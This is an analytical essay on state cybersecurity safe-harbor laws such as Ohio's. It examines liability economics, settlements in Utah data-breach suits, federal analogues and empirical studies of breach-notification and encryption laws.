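Calfee and Craswell showed that court errors can distort how much care firms take even if courts are equally likely to be too strict and too lenient. In their example with such errors, firms usually took too much care, and were likely to take too little only where the best policy was to reduce the risk almost to zero. Risk-averse firms are even more inclined to take excessive care. Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) adds that the errors must be fairly small to produce excessive care, because extra care does little to protect a firm if courts are wildly unpredictable.

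Many firms that hold customer data are more likely to underspend on security than to overspend, because they can escape liability for a breach regardless of how careful they were. Ohio's economic loss doctrine can end a negligence claim however badly the firm behaved, and many customers with small losses never sue. Calfee and Craswell found that when the chance of escaping liability does not depend on the defendant's own care, it encourages too little care without any offsetting push toward more. These barriers to suing also leave less liability for a safe harbor to remove.

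Firms may value certainty in addition to the savings they expect from a safe harbor. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that sophisticated corporations will accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear. If so, a legislature could require more security in exchange for a clear safe harbor than the arithmetic above suggests. Ohio gave up much of that bargaining power by using a vague standard, "reasonably conforms."

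Unpredictable courts may also discourage useful businesses from operating. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, modeled firms whose work benefits society more than it benefits them, such as a company deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. In the model, a regulator first classifies each design as safe or unsafe, and sometimes gets it wrong. Full immunity for firms that comply is best if even the firms that skip needed precautions do more good than harm. Otherwise, compliance should reduce damages without eliminating them. Schwartzstein and Shleifer thought full immunity might suit some drugs with very high social benefits, but not cars or airplanes.

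Their argument is the best theoretical case for a complete shield, but it fits the state laws poorly. It relies on someone sorting the firms before an accident, which nobody does in Ohio. It also assumes that firms do too little of the activity. Shavell describes the opposite problem, in which a firm that escapes liability by meeting the standard of care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it does too much of the risky activity. For example, a retailer with a shield has little legal reason to delete customer records it no longer needs, unless its framework requires it.

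### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Economists call a firm "judgment-proof" if it could cause more harm than it can pay for. In Shavell's model, such a firm ignores any harm beyond the value of its assets, because it cannot lose more than that in a lawsuit.

If a firm facing the same $50 million breach had only $3 million in assets, it would have the same choice as the firm that expected to pay 30 percent of $10 million. It would spend $100,000 on care, when society would want $400,000. A shield that required $200,000 of care would improve its security, but only to half the spending society would want. A firm with $1 million in assets, like the firm with q = 0.1, would spend nothing and turn the shield down, because bankruptcy already gives it most of the protection that the legislature is offering.

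Even a large company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, points out that every customer of a software company runs the same code, so one faulty update can do more damage in a few hours than the company earns in a year. Similarly, a frontier AI developer's models could contribute to harm that exceeds the developer's assets.

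A firm that often escapes lawsuits is a different case because it can pay damages. Shavell explains that the standard remedy is to multiply damages by 1/q. If the firm with q = 0.3 had to pay a little over three times the harm whenever a claim succeeded, it would spend $200,000 on care without a shield. Punitive damages are the closest thing to this multiplier in American tort law, though courts do not calculate them that way. Connecticut and Texas offer relief from punitive damages.

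Multiplying damages has no effect on a firm that would already lose everything it owns. For such firms, Shavell considers compulsory liability insurance, minimum asset requirements, and liability for a larger company that controls the firm's behavior. Insurance works best if the insurer can observe the firm's precautions and set premiums to match. Direct regulation is another option. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four factors that decide between regulation and liability: inability to pay, escape from suit, administrative costs, and whether the firm or the government knows more about the risk.

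### How a shield becomes a ceiling

Governments often combine regulation with liability, requiring everyone to meet a minimum standard and also letting victims sue. Shavell gave an example in which parties could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the regulator could not tell how much each would cause. With regulation alone, the best standard required each party to spend $86.12 on care. With lawsuits added, when parties had $80,000 in assets and victims sued 90 percent of the time, the best standard fell to $70. That standard affected only parties who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because fear of being sued made the rest spend more than $70. With $60,000 in assets and a 50 percent chance of being sued, liability added nothing and the best standard was again $86.12.

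A full liability shield removes the pressure that made the more dangerous parties exceed the minimum. Shavell noted that complying with a regulation did not generally protect a firm from being sued, and his model suggests this is sensible. A legislature that grants immunity should therefore demand more than it would in an ordinary safety regulation.

Hamin, Brackett and Herr (2024), in *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate*, call a safe harbor a behavioral "ceiling" because the law requires nothing beyond it. In *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (2016), the law professor Susan Morse contrasts safe harbors with "sure shipwrecks", rules that identify conduct as definitely illegal. A Dalhousie University law-library note, *convergence versus bunching* (2015), describes her claim that the two create different incentives. In the example, a $200,000 safe harbor can lead firms that would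 spend more or less than that to move toward it. A rule that spending less than $100,000 is always negligent would mainly affect firms below that amount, which would tend to bunch just above it.

In an interview in the University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025), Morse illustrates safe harbors with lobbyists, who tend to spend exactly $10 on an official's food and drink if the government promises not to question spending up to that amount. She also found that people try hard to stay within safe harbors even when no law requires it. In 2004, Texas told school districts that they would not raise an audit flag if special education students made up no more than 8.5 percent of enrollment. Over the next decade, the statewide share fell from 11.7 to 8.6 percent.

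The rule that harmed the Texas students was not addressed to them. Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, argues that such harm is especially likely when an intermediary applies the rule, because people may treat conduct outside the safe harbor as illegal. A cybersecurity shield could have a similar effect if insurers or corporate customers refused to deal with any firm that lacked a listed framework. Their refusal would help where the firm's security was poor, but it would burden a small company with sound practices and no certificate.

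Bambauer and Teplinsky would address the ceiling problem by making requirements rigorous enough to ensure strong security even if firms do no more. But tougher requirements cost more. In the example, a shield would have to cost $400,000 to avoid weakening safety at the firm that faces $50 million of harm, but the firm with q = 0.3 would refuse any shield that cost more than $280,000. Musser argues that if every company always meets the conditions, they are too weak to improve much. Ohio's scaling factors and Texas's size tiers could help by requiring more of some firms than others, but number of employees is a crude measure of harm.

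### Dempsey's floor and shield

In *Standards for Software Liability*, Dempsey proposes two tests for software makers, one for the product and one for the development process. The product test is a rule-based floor that would make a company liable for specific, well-known flaws, drawn partly from a list of common software weaknesses that the nonprofit MITRE Corporation keeps under a government contract. For other flaws, a shield would limit liability for companies that followed a sound development process. Dempsey thinks existing frameworks for secure development are too indefinite to settle liability on their own, because they describe how to develop software but set no limit on flaws.

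The floor addresses two weaknesses of a shield on its own. The first is that a firm that expected to pay for only 10 percent of the harm spent nothing on prevention. If listed flaws made its carelessness easy to prove, it might expect to pay for 20 percent until it fixed them. Spending nothing would then cost it $200,000, while spending $100,000 on fixes would bring its total cost to $160,000. The second is that a firm can comply only on paper. The floor would make this less attractive, since written policies would not excuse a product with a listed flaw.

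It would not affect the firm with $1 million in assets, which already expects to lose everything in a suit. A list can also cover only some flaws. Hamin and colleagues observe that simple practices are easy to audit but may not guarantee secure software, while broader standards catch more design flaws but give companies less certainty. Dempsey's combination makes sense if the worst flaws are also the easiest to define, as with a password that nobody can change. But a mistake in how a company's systems trust one another may be just as dangerous and much harder to put on a list.

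### What each outcome would look like in data

The four outcomes would leave different traces.

| Outcome | Uptake | Security practices | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield raises care | Rises after the law passes | Improve, including when outsiders test them | Fall |
| Paper compliance | Rises, especially for cheap ready-made programs | Documents multiply; tested practices stay the same or get worse | Stay level or rise |
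| Firms ignore the shield | Hardly changes; few defendants invoke it | No change | No change |
| Shield acts as a ceiling | Rises among firms that already had strong security | Firms cut back to what the framework requires | Rise among those firms |

Breach counts alone are not enough to identify the outcome. They would stay level if firms ignored the shield, but also if firms that already met the conditions gained immunity without changing anything. Those firms would appear in court records, invoking the shield based on programs that predate it. An average can also hide opposite effects if small firms improve while heavily exposed ones cut back. And if protected companies disclose breaches earlier, as the attorneys general's group hoped, reported breaches could rise while actual breaches fell.

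Clustering at a threshold does not prove that the threshold did harm, because firms may have moved up to it rather than down. In *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) used more than 26 million tax files from an Italian program that told small businesses how much revenue they had to declare to face a lower risk of audit. Many declared just enough, but the researchers estimated that publishing the thresholds raised declared revenue by 6.3 to 7.7 percent on average, compared with keeping them secret.

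The state laws offer ways to test whether firms respond to the legal protection. When a framework is revised, firms that follow it for that protection would be expected to upgrade before the legal deadline, which is a year in Ohio and six months in Connecticut. Firms that follow it because an insurer or customer insists would be expected to upgrade on that party's schedule. Texas limits its shield to firms with fewer than 250 employees, so if the shield changes behavior, security programs should become more common among firms just under that limit than among those just over it.

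## Who has used the shields: court records, agency records and surveys

Shortly before Ohio's law took effect in 2018, one of its sponsors, Senator Kevin Bacon, agreed that it was not really a safe harbor and expected court cases to expose its weaknesses, according to an *Akron Legal News* column by Weiner (2018). Eleven web searches (five about Ohio, four about Utah and two about the state laws in general) found no decision or pleading in which a defendant invoked one of the shields. The searches did not cover court dockets or case-law databases, where most pleadings are, and none focused on Connecticut or Iowa, so some firms may have raised the defense without attracting attention. A big win is less likely to have gone unnoticed, because law firms that defend data breach suits advertise their victories.

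### Settlements in Utah

Utah is a promising place to look because its defense has been in the Utah Code since May 2021 and appears to cover contract claims as well as torts. That October, Troutman Pepper (2021) noted that nobody had yet tested its breadth. Since then, at least four data-breach class actions in Utah's federal court have ended in a settlement or a request to approve one. Judge Kimball (2024) considered a trucking company's settlement in *Vansickle v. C.R. England*. The amounts in the other three cases come from Bloomberg Law's *Lender Snap Finance's Breach Settlement Nets Attorneys $500,000* (2024) and *Progressive Leasing Agrees to Pay $3.25 Million After Data Hack* (2025), and from Resch, Parkhill and Ferich's *Plaintiffs' Motion and Memorandum of Law* (2026), a request for approval of the Academy Mortgage settlement.

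| Company | People affected | Settlement | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snap Finance | More than 60,000 | $1.8 million, approved January 2024 | Under $30 |
| Progressive Leasing | At least 216,000 | $3.25 million, proposed October 2025 | About $15 or less |
| Academy Mortgage | About 285,000 | $1.995 million, proposed August 2026 | About $7 |

All three breaches happened after Utah's law took effect. The amounts per person are small, but that does not mean the shield reduced them, since the suits differed in many other ways. A useful comparison would match these settlements with settlements over breaches of similar data in states without a shield.

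The suit against Academy shows how long a case can run without a ruling on the shield. In March 2023, the company discovered that the ransomware gang BlackCat had broken into its network. Academy refused to pay a ransom, and the gang published mortgage applications, passports and fingerprints. According to the defense firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, the court first dismissed the customers' complaint because they had not shown that the breach had harmed them. After they amended the complaint, Academy moved to dismiss it again. In October 2025, Judge David Barlow let most of the claims go forward, including those for negligence and breach of implied contract.

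ABA Banking Journal's *Utah federal court declines to dismiss data breach class action* (2025) summarizes Academy's arguments that the plaintiffs had no concrete injury and had not alleged enough facts to support their claims. The summary does not include an argument based on the shield, which is unsurprising so early in a case.

The motion to approve the settlement is more informative. Lawyers who ask a judge to approve a class settlement must explain why their clients should accept less than they might win at trial, so they have good reason to mention anything that could defeat the claims. The lawyers suing Academy listed summary judgment, class certification, fights over expert witnesses and a likely appeal as risks, but not Utah's shield, which is also missing from their list of legal authorities. This suggests that they did not see the shield as a serious threat, but the evidence is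 weak because these motions contain a lot of stock language and the parties may have discussed the shield in private during their two mediations.

The settlement also requires Academy to change its business practices to improve data security. The motion gives few details, so the changes may be modest. But if Academy had won early under the shield, the plaintiffs would have had no leverage to demand them. Any estimate of how shields affect security should account for the improvements that firms would have made in settlements without a shield.

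Progressive Leasing settled with even less examination of its security. A scheduling order described in *In re Progressive Leasing Breach Litigation Settlement Agreement* (2025) at first limited the parties to seeking evidence about whether the case should proceed as a class action. They could not seek evidence that bore solely on the strength of a claim or defense, which would have included most evidence about whether Progressive's program conformed to a framework. Judge Barlow dismissed some claims in January 2025. Progressive filed its answer on February 6, and on March 10 the parties asked him to pause the case for mediation.

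Progressive would have pleaded the shield in that answer. The agreement records that the answer was filed, but not which defenses it raised. According to the agreement, both sides also exchanged detailed mediation statements about liability. If Progressive used the shield to bargain for a lower payment, the evidence would be in those statements, which are not public.

### Ohio suits that ended too early to test the shield

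Courts in Ohio have dismissed several data breach suits without needing to consider the defendant's security program. The negligence claims in *Tucker* failed under the economic loss doctrine. Other suits failed for lack of standing, meaning the plaintiffs had not shown an actual or imminent injury. In June 2023, for example, the Ohio Court of Claims dismissed a suit against Cincinnati State, a public college of the kind that Ohio's shield covers. Criminals had stolen files from the college's network, but the court considered the risk of identity theft speculative because it depended on what the criminals did next.

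A Franklin County judge dismissed another suit, over a June 2024 cyberattack on a nonprofit that provides rehabilitation services. The plaintiffs had not alleged that anyone had misused their information or that they had unreimbursed losses, according to Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *GRSM Multi-State Team Secures Dismissal of Ohio Data Breach Class Action*. The firm, which defended the nonprofit, does not mention the shield in its account.

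For a defendant, lack of standing is a better argument than the shield in almost every way. Courts consider it first, it can end the whole case, and the firm does not have to prove that it protected anything. If the argument usually works, firms have little need for a second defense that requires a written program and expert witnesses.

Challenges to plaintiffs' standing may succeed less often in future. When an Ohio appeals court revived the suit over the state's unemployment system in July 2025, almost seven years after the shield took effect, it noted that standing based on a risk of identity theft appeared to be a new question for the state's appellate courts. In that decision, *Jessica v. Ohio Dept. of Job & Family Servs*, Judge Mentel (2025) distinguished an earlier federal case in which a thief broke into a car and took data tapes along with the stereo. The thief might have thrown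 the tapes away, whereas the hackers in Ohio had deliberately taken over people's accounts. If more plaintiffs can now establish standing, more defendants will have a use for the shield. This suit is unlikely to test it, because the defendant is a state agency and the law protects businesses.

### How much to infer from the missing rulings

A shortage of court rulings is weak evidence of how many firms plead the defense. Suppose 60 companies in a state face data breach suits over several years. Judges dismiss 25 of the suits, 32 settle after the company files its answer, and only 3 reach a ruling on summary judgment. Suppose also that one company in three has a program that might qualify for the defense, and that each of those companies pleads it. The chance that none of the three rulings involved the defense would still be 30 percent.

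The 35 answers would be much more informative. If a third of companies pleaded the shield, the chance of finding it in none of the 35 would be less than one in a million. If only a tenth did, the chance would be about 2.5 percent. The one-third and one-tenth rates are invented for illustration, and both calculations treat the companies as independent of one another. Someone with access to the dockets could read the answers in data breach suits in Ohio, Utah and Iowa and count how many mention the state's law.

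That count could overstate use. Defense lawyers often plead every argument that might apply, partly because they may lose the right to raise it later, so some would cite the shield before checking whether their client had a qualifying program. A company that went on to produce evidence of conformity would be a stronger sign of use. Connecticut would need separate treatment because its law matters only when a plaintiff seeks punitive damages.

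A shield could also discourage people from suing, and suits that were never filed wouldn't appear in any docket. For example, a plaintiffs' lawyer might decide not to sue a company that has an ISO 27001 certificate. A researcher could look for this effect by comparing suits per reported breach in Ohio and neighboring states before and after 2018. But plaintiffs' lawyers usually can't see a company's security program before they sue, so I expect the effect to be small.

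### Security surveys in a state without a shield

Court records cover only firms that were sued. To learn whether a shield persuades firms to adopt a framework, researchers would also have to ask firms that have not had a breach. For *Defining "Reasonable" Cybersecurity*, Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis (2023) worked with the Indiana attorney general's office to survey organizations in the state. Indiana has no law like Ohio's, so the survey can show what organizations do without a shield, but not what a shield would change.

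The researchers reportedly emailed more than 3,000 organizations and received 197 complete responses, a rate of about 6 percent. Such a low rate could bias the results, because organizations that take security seriously are probably more willing to answer questions about it. If 20 percent of the organizations used a framework and were three times as likely to reply as the rest, framework users would make up about 43 percent of respondents, more than double their true share.

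The survey asked about the use of frameworks developed by outsiders, which Ohio's law rewards, so the same questions would suit a survey of Ohio firms. Based on the results, Shackelford and colleagues argued for a minimum set of widely recognized practices for everyone, with further guidance for each industry. They also wanted consumers to know and use their rights, but a shield makes those rights less valuable.

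*State of Hoosier Cybersecurity 2025*, a follow-up by Boustead, Shackelford and Makridis (2025), found that Indiana organizations had continued to add protections. When asked what had changed since 2021, they most often mentioned multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, which Millbrook's exempted server lacked), remote backups and antivirus software. About 63 percent trained their staff in security, and 34 percent had revised their incident response plans. Many still had no dedicated security professional.

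Only 11 percent reported a successful attack since spring 2021, which the researchers thought might reflect better defenses. The figure might also reflect a shorter period, since they collected the new responses in 2023 and compared them with the three years before spring 2021. Organizations also can't report attacks they never noticed.

The Indiana organizations reported better security without a shield, so similar improvements among Ohio firms over the same period would not by themselves show that Ohio's law had worked. Insurance is one of several other possible causes. The share of Indiana respondents with cyber insurance rose from 50 percent in 2020 to 64 percent in 2023, and Boustead and colleagues point out that insurers can audit their customers and help them decide what to fix first. To isolate the effect of a shield, a survey would need to ask firms in both states the same questions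 before and after Ohio's law took effect, and record what their insurers required.

### Lower penalties under federal health law

In January 2021, Congress amended the HITECH Act, a health-technology law, to reward security practices in health care. When the Department of Health and Human Services investigates a possible violation of HIPAA's security rules, it must consider whether the organization had used "recognized security practices" for at least the previous 12 months. These include practices based on NIST's work and on guidance written for the health industry. The department may respond by reducing a fine, ending an audit early or asking for less in a settlement. It cannot impose a larger fine because an organization lacks these practices.

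An article from The NewsLink Group calls the amendment the "HIPAA Safe Harbor Act" and lists it with the laws of Ohio and Utah. The name is misleading because the amendment does not affect private lawsuits. As a pharmacy chain, Millbrook would have to follow HIPAA. It could therefore ask the department for a smaller fine, but the amendment would give it no new defense against Okafor.

The amendment does avoid one weakness of Ohio's law. A court considering Millbrook's affirmative defense must decide whether Millbrook conformed or not, whereas the department can reduce a fine a little for a program that mostly worked. The department has also said that an organization must show that it uses the practices actively and consistently, not just that it adopted them on paper. The exempted server would count against Millbrook, but good practices elsewhere could still earn it some credit.

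Organizations get little certainty in exchange for this flexibility, because the department has to consider their practices but does not have to reduce the fine by any particular amount. The chance of a fine is also low. Health organizations report several hundred large breaches each year, and only a small fraction lead to a payment. A hospital that doesn't expect to be fined has little reason to spend money on reducing a fine.

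To measure uptake, researchers would need to know how many organizations submitted evidence of recognized practices and how much the department reduced each penalty as a result. The department's settlement announcements usually describe the violations and the payment but don't explain how it set the amount. A low payment could therefore reflect good security practices, a weak case or an organization that couldn't afford more.

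### Advance approval under the SAFETY Act

Uptake is easier to see under the SAFETY Act of 2002, because firms must apply to the Department of Homeland Security for protection. The act offers two main levels of protection for anti-terrorism technologies, including services and software. "Designation" limits the seller's liability to an amount of insurance that the department sets, and rules out punitive damages. "Certification" requires more evidence that the technology works, and adds a presumption that the seller can use the government contractor defense. A plaintiff can overcome that presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when it applied.

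The department has approved hundreds of technologies, including the National Football League's guidelines for stadium security. Firms are evidently willing to undergo an outside review in return for legal protection. No state cybersecurity shield requires such a review. It is unclear from the number of approvals how many of these technologies would have existed without the protection. Sellers can also advertise an approval, so some may value the endorsement more than the protection.

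The protection applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an attack was an act of terrorism, so its use is a poor guide to how often firms would use a shield against ordinary data breaches. The protection also covers a particular technology rather than everything the seller does. In 2015, the department certified products from FireEye, a cybersecurity company. Five years later, as Shackelford and colleagues recount, intruders used a compromised supplier to break into FireEye's network and steal its attack-testing tools.

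The best-known attempt to use the act in court followed the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, in which a gunman fired on a concert from a hotel owned by MGM Resorts. A security contractor at the concert held a SAFETY Act certification. In 2018, MGM asked federal courts to declare that this certification also protected MGM from lawsuits by more than 1,000 victims. MGM later agreed to settle for up to $800 million, and no court ruled on the argument. Courts may therefore never test even a government-approved shield when a defendant has strong reasons to settle.

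### Why a firm might decline the offer

Lawyers have offered several explanations for why firms might ignore the state shields, but most are predictions rather than reports from companies that considered a shield and rejected it. In 2021, lawyers told Victoria Hudgins of Law.com that some companies might ignore the incentive because they wanted to avoid burdensome duties, according to an extract in Dissent (2021), *As States Offer Data Breach 'Safe Harbors,' Not All Companies Are Receptive*. The burden would be small for a company that already followed HIPAA or a NIST framework, and larger for other companies. If so, the shields mostly attract firms that don't need to improve their security.

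Proving compliance is another obstacle. The law firm ZwillGen expected firms to struggle to show that they qualified under Ohio's law, partly because NIST's framework has no standard certification process. Compliance with industry rules can also be disputed. HIPAA, for instance, labels some security measures "addressable" rather than required, which leaves room to argue about whether a hospital should have adopted them.

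Chris Cronin, in a Law.com article that the security consultancy Halock republished in part, argues that firms are safer relying on the ordinary standard of reasonable care. He has a point, because if Millbrook pleaded the shield, it would take on a burden of proof and invite questions about every control in its framework, including many unrelated to the theft. But a firm can deny that it was careless and also plead the shield, so Cronin's argument is mainly a reason not to buy a program just for the shield.

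Firms also pay for the program long before they see any benefit from the shield. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* explains that the program must already be running when the breach occurs. In the earlier example, the shield saved Millbrook about $2 million in a settlement. If Millbrook has a 5 percent chance of such a breach each year, the shield is worth about $100,000 a year. Millbrook would not spend more than that to qualify unless the program had other benefits, such as preventing breaches or satisfying a large customer.

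Insurance could reduce the benefit further. If Millbrook's insurer would pay most of the settlement, the insurer would also keep most of the $2 million, and Millbrook would gain only if its premium fell. Premium data could therefore help show what the shields are worth. If insurers believe Ohio's law will reduce their payouts, they should be willing to give firms in Ohio a larger discount for conforming to a framework than they give similar firms in Indiana.

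## Statistical studies of data breaches, security laws and security frameworks

Counting court pleadings would show whether sued firms use a shield, but finding out whether a shield reduces breaches would require comparing states that have one with states that don't. Seven web searches and one search of a preprint archive found no study that estimates the effect of Ohio's law, or of any other state shield, on security spending, breaches or lawsuits, though they could have missed unpublished work. The closest evidence comes from studies of breach-notification laws, which require organizations to notify people whose data they lose.

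### Why the effect of a state shield is hard to see

Researchers usually study this kind of question with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a law with the change in places that did not. Suppose reported breaches in Ohio rose from 100 in the two years before its shield to 110 in the two years after, while breaches in similar states rose by 20 percent. Ohio would have had 120 breaches if it had followed the same trend, so the estimate is that the law prevented 10. This assumes that only the law made Ohio's trend differ, so researchers usually check whether the trends matched before the law passed.

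Small effects are hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose Ohio had 100 reported breaches before the law, and researchers expect another 100 afterward if the law does nothing. If breaches are independent of one another, the difference between the two counts has a standard error of about 14 (the square root of 100 + 100). A law that cut breaches by 10 percent would lower the expected count by about 10, which is well within the normal variation.

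Researchers usually rule out chance only when the measured effect is at least about two standard errors, which here means a fall of about 28 percent. A law that cut breaches by 10 percent would produce a measured fall that large only about one time in nine. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 10 percent cut, researchers would need about 1,500 breaches in each period.

Even that is optimistic, because the comparison states also have random variation. If Ohio's comparison group also had about 100 breaches per period, the standard error would rise from 14 to 20 percent. Breaches also cluster, since an attack on one payroll company can force dozens of its clients to report a breach. And few firms may respond to the law. If a fifth of Ohio's firms adopted a framework because of the shield, and each cut its risk by a quarter, breaches would fall by only 5 percent. Detecting a drop that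 small would take about 6,000 breaches in each period.

Pooling the nine states with shields would help less than it seems, because their laws differ. Crowell & Moring sorts them into three groups based on their design, and averaging the effects of Ohio's affirmative defense and Nebraska's bar on class actions makes little sense. Only Ohio, Utah and Iowa offer an affirmative defense to most kinds of firms for having a security program, and Iowa has done so only since 2023. If researchers study Ohio alone, anything else that changed there after 2018 could look like an effect of the law. They could partly address this by pretending that each of the other states passed a shield in 2018 and checking how often the imaginary law seems to work as well as Ohio's.

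A firm's location is also a poor measure of whether Ohio's law protects it. A retailer in Columbus with customers in 30 states could face suits in courts that don't apply Ohio's defense, while a retailer in Indiana might be able to use the defense if someone sued it in Ohio. Some of the "treated" firms are therefore only partly protected, and some of the "untreated" ones have a little protection. Both problems make the law's effect look smaller than it is.

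Finally, researchers see only the breaches that somebody reports. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, list 14 states that began publishing information about breaches between 2005 and 2019. When a state starts to publish, the number of known breaches can jump even if the number of actual breaches stays the same. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023) study these reporting patterns, and how they differ across states, in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*. A study of Ohio's shield would also need to examine reporting patterns, because a firm that feels protected may be more willing to report a breach.

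### A legal reward for encrypting patient data

Many notification laws contain something close to a conditional shield, because they excuse an organization from notifying people if the lost data was encrypted (scrambled so that only someone with the key can read it). Like Ohio's law, this exemption rewards a precaution the organization took before the loss. It is much simpler, though, because an organization can tell in advance whether it has encrypted a file.

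Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, studied how exempting encrypted data from breach-notification laws affected the use of encryption at 4,325 American hospitals from 2005 to 2008. They compared states with a blanket exemption, which applied even if a thief had the key, with states that had a limited exemption or none. In the blanket-exemption states, the share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38 percent before the notification law to 52 percent after it. In the other states with notification laws, it rose from 50 to 54 percent. The blanket exemption therefore seems to have led roughly one hospital in ten to adopt encryption.

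Encryption was spreading across the country in these years, so the researchers checked whether something other than the exemption could explain their result. Some states exempted encrypted data but excluded hospitals from the notification law, so the exemption gave hospitals no benefit. Adoption in those states rose by about 8 percentage points, almost the same as in states that excluded hospitals and had no blanket exemption. Hospitals covered by the law therefore appear to have responded to the exemption rather than to something else about the states that offered it.

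Miller and Tucker found that hospitals with encryption were 0.4 percentage points more likely to have a publicized loss of patient data than hospitals without it, after allowing for differences in size, finances and computer systems. In an average year, 1.9 percent of the hospitals in the study had such a loss.

That comparison could still mislead, because hospitals with more to lose might be more likely to buy encryption. The researchers therefore used the exemption as an "instrument", something that pushes hospitals to encrypt but has no other effect on whether they lose data. This isolates the hospitals that encrypted because of the law, for which encryption raised the chance of a publicized loss by an estimated 1.5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.0 to 1.9).

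Miller and Tucker suggest that staff became careless once they believed the data was safe. The increase came mainly from lost equipment and fraud by insiders, which encryption does little to prevent. They describe a Michigan nurse whose stolen laptop held the records of 28,400 patients. The data was encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer. They also suspect that hospitals encrypt less thoroughly when they do it for a legal reward than when they want to protect their data.

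Both explanations are plausible, but the estimate is suspiciously large. About half the hospitals used encryption, so an effect of 1.5 points implies an annual risk of about 1.2 percent without it and 2.7 percent with it. To explain that gap, carelessness would have to more than double the number of publicized losses. The study's survey data also show only whether a hospital used encryption, so a hospital that encrypted a few laptops counted the same as one that encrypted everything.

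More importantly, the study measures publicized losses of data, not harm to patients. A stolen laptop counts as a loss even if encryption keeps the thief from reading it. Miller and Tucker acknowledge that encryption very likely limits the harm from stolen data. Their study is therefore good evidence that organizations will adopt a precaution in return for legal relief, at least when the condition is clear and the relief is certain. Ohio's shield has neither a clear condition nor certain relief. The study is weaker evidence about whether the precaution made patients safer.

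The age of the data is another reason for caution. Lost equipment and physical or remote theft made up 78 percent of the breaches at medical organizations, and hacking only 2 percent. The hospitals in the study had eight publicized hacking incidents, too few to analyze. A modern study would need to account for ransomware attacks like the one on Academy Mortgage.

### Web servers before and after California's notification law

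Researchers can avoid the problem of unreported breaches by measuring security practices directly. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) measures the age of the web server software used by 213,810 American companies. Web servers usually send the name and version of their software along with each page, and the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of websites, had kept this information. Murciano-Goroff looked up when each version came out to work out how old a company's software was in a given month.

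He then tested the effect of the country's first breach-notification law, which California passed in 2002. The law covers any company that holds data about Californians, wherever the company is based, so a national retailer in Ohio would be a poor comparison. He therefore used only businesses with local customers, such as restaurants, florists and nursing homes, and dropped the states that border California. A study of Ohio's safe harbor could use the same method.

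After the law, California companies that used Apache, the most popular server software, ran versions about a third of a month newer than they otherwise would have, a 1.7 percent improvement on an average age of 19 months. Other assumptions about companies that hid their version number raised the estimate to as much as 2.7 percent. In the estimates he highlights, companies with more than 250 employees improved by 6.6 to 7.9 percent. He found no significant change among users of Microsoft's server software, though he could detect only major version changes from its replies.

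California was the only state with such a law during this period, and the usual methods of calculating a margin of error tend to make it too small when only one state has the law. But the effect is small enough that the exact margin hardly matters. The law could still have been worthwhile if slightly newer software prevented many attacks, so Murciano-Goroff also checked whether companies with older software were more likely to be hacked.

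Websites running older software were more likely to be hacked, though the link was weak. Among 172,613 websites running Apache between 2005 and 2018, only 423 appeared in a public database as victims of a hack. In his model, doubling the age of the software goes with about 12 percent higher odds of a hack in a given year. (His text gives an increase of 18.5 percent for each additional month, but that misreads the coefficient, which applies to the logarithm of age.) He warns that the result is a correlation, not a causal estimate.

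If the association were causal, software that was 2 percent newer would reduce the odds of a hack by about a third of 1 percent, or by a little over 1 percent for the larger companies. Researchers could not detect effects that small in any count of reported breaches. A law can therefore measurably change what firms do without visibly changing the number of breaches.

His method would work well for studying Ohio's law. Outsiders can scan servers every month whether or not a company has reported a breach, and the study detected a change of about 2 percent. Scans would also show whether firms improved their systems or only their documents. They would miss staff training, backups and most of what happens inside a firm's network, so a null result would not prove that the law had no effect.

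### Conflicting studies of notification laws

Vaaler and Greenwood counted the breaches and the lost records in each state and the District of Columbia every year from 2005 to 2019, using a database from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit. Neither number fell significantly after states passed notification laws. Laws that let people sue a firm for notifying them late did no better than other notification laws. The results were the same when they separated outside attacks from employees' mistakes, and when they left out breaches that the database had taken from state attorneys general.

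These results do not rule out effects large enough to matter, although the paper calls them "precisely estimated nulls". The table shows each estimate as a percentage, with its 95 percent confidence interval.

| Outcome | Type of law | Best estimate | Range the data leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of breaches | Any notification law | 4% fall | 24% fall to 21% rise |
| Number of breaches | Law with a right to sue | 12% rise | 42% fall to 119% rise |
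| Records lost | Any notification law | 16% rise | 71% fall to more than a fourfold increase |
| Records lost | Law with a right to sue | Twofold increase | 69% fall to nearly a 14-fold increase |

The first two rows of the table depend on reading the coefficient in Vaaler and Greenwood's model as a proportional change in breaches, which is what a coefficient normally measures in a Poisson regression. Vaaler and Greenwood interpret it as a change in the number of breaches. If the change is proportional, notification laws could have prevented almost a quarter of breaches without the study detecting the effect.

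Part of the problem is the study's test of what counts as a meaningful effect. The threshold is 36 percent of a standard deviation, or 6.75 breaches per state per year. The database held a little over 9,000 breaches in 2022, or roughly 12 for each state and year in the study. A law could therefore cut breaches in half and still fall short of the threshold. The standard deviation is large because states differ enormously in size, and this makes it far too easy to conclude that a law has no meaningful effect.

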